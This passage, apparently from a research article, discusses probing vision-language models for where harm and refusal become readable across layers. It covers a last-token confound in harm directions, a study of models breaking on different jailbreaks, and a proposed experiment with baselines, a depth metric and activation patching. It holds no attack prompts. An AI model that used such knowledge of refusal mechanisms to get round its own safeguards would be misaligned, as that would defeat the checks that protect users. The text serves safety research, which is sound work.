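However, the last token of an instruction can introduce a confound. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction at this position in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the scores along that direction largely depended on which token ended the instruction. If harmful instructions more often end in a question mark, for example, the direction may partly detect punctuation. This weakens the evidence from the clusters, but it doesn't explain the answers to the cake and bomb questions.

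Most of the VLM prompt probes described earlier read the last token of the whole prompt. If VLMs resemble these text models, their layer profiles may partly show where a refusal becomes predictable, rather than where harm does. But Zheng and colleagues' detector recognised most malicious prompts at that position, even though the unmodified model rarely refused them. The activations must therefore have contained more than the model's decision, although the extra information could have been the prompt's topic.

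### A direct comparison

A single experiment could test most of these explanations. Researchers would record activations from every layer of one VLM at the last token of the instruction, of the prompt and of a response, then repeat the measurements in at least two other VLMs. All instructions would end with the same token, and every concept would have the same number of examples.

| Concept | Contrast |
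|---|---|
| Topic | Harmless requests about chemistry or finance |
| Visual content | Indoor or outdoor photos with the same question |
| Sentiment | Pleased or angry messages about the same subject |
| Truthfulness | True or false statements about an image |
| Refusal wording | Answers or polite refusals, all to harmless requests |
| Obvious harm | Requests that state a harmful aim, or harmless requests with similar words |
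| Context-dependent harm | Image–text pairs in which one small change makes a harmless combination dangerous |

With 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples per concept, a measured probe accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Existing datasets for context-dependent harm are too small for this. SSU-Bench has 117 pairs (234 inputs), so a 4:1 split would leave only about 47 inputs for testing, and the standard error at the same accuracy would be 4.4 points. Both members of a pair should stay in the same split.

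Running the same linear probes on a copy of the network with random weights would show how much a probe can learn from words and image features that pass through an untrained network. A word-count classifier and a classifier using only the vision encoder would show how well the text or image alone predicts the label.

To compare depths, researchers could find the first layer where a probe achieves 90% of its maximum improvement over chance:

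$$l^* = \min\left\{l : A_l - 0.5 \ge 0.9\,(A_{\max} - 0.5)\right\}$$

Here $A_l$ is held-out accuracy at layer $l$. The threshold is 90.5% if the maximum accuracy is 95%, but 77% if the maximum is 80%, so researchers should report the maximum too. Otherwise, a weak probe whose accuracy never improves could make a difficult concept appear shallow.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of harm become readable as early as topic and sentiment, well above the baselines | Safety is readable at a shallow depth |
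| Obvious harm is early, but word counts or the untrained network do almost as well | The early signal is mostly wording |
| Obvious harm is early, but context-dependent harm comes well after visual content | Simple cues are shallow, while judging the combination is deeper |
| Context-dependent harm and visual content both appear late | Image information reaches the token late, so the delay isn't specific to safety |
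| All concepts appear early, including truthfulness | Early readability isn't specific to safety |
| Response probes detect refusal wording as early as harm, and fail when harmful and harmless answers have similar wording | The response probes mainly detect refusals |

Researchers would also need to patch activations between the matched examples at each layer, measuring ordinary refusals as well as safety verdicts, to find where harm begins to affect the answer. If a probe could read context-dependent harm at layer 8, but patching the positions that carry it changed refusals only from layer 16 onward, then safety would be readable in a shallow layer but affect behaviour only in deeper ones. Researchers could repeat the test after supplying the first few words of an answer to see whether that effect lasts beyond the opening.
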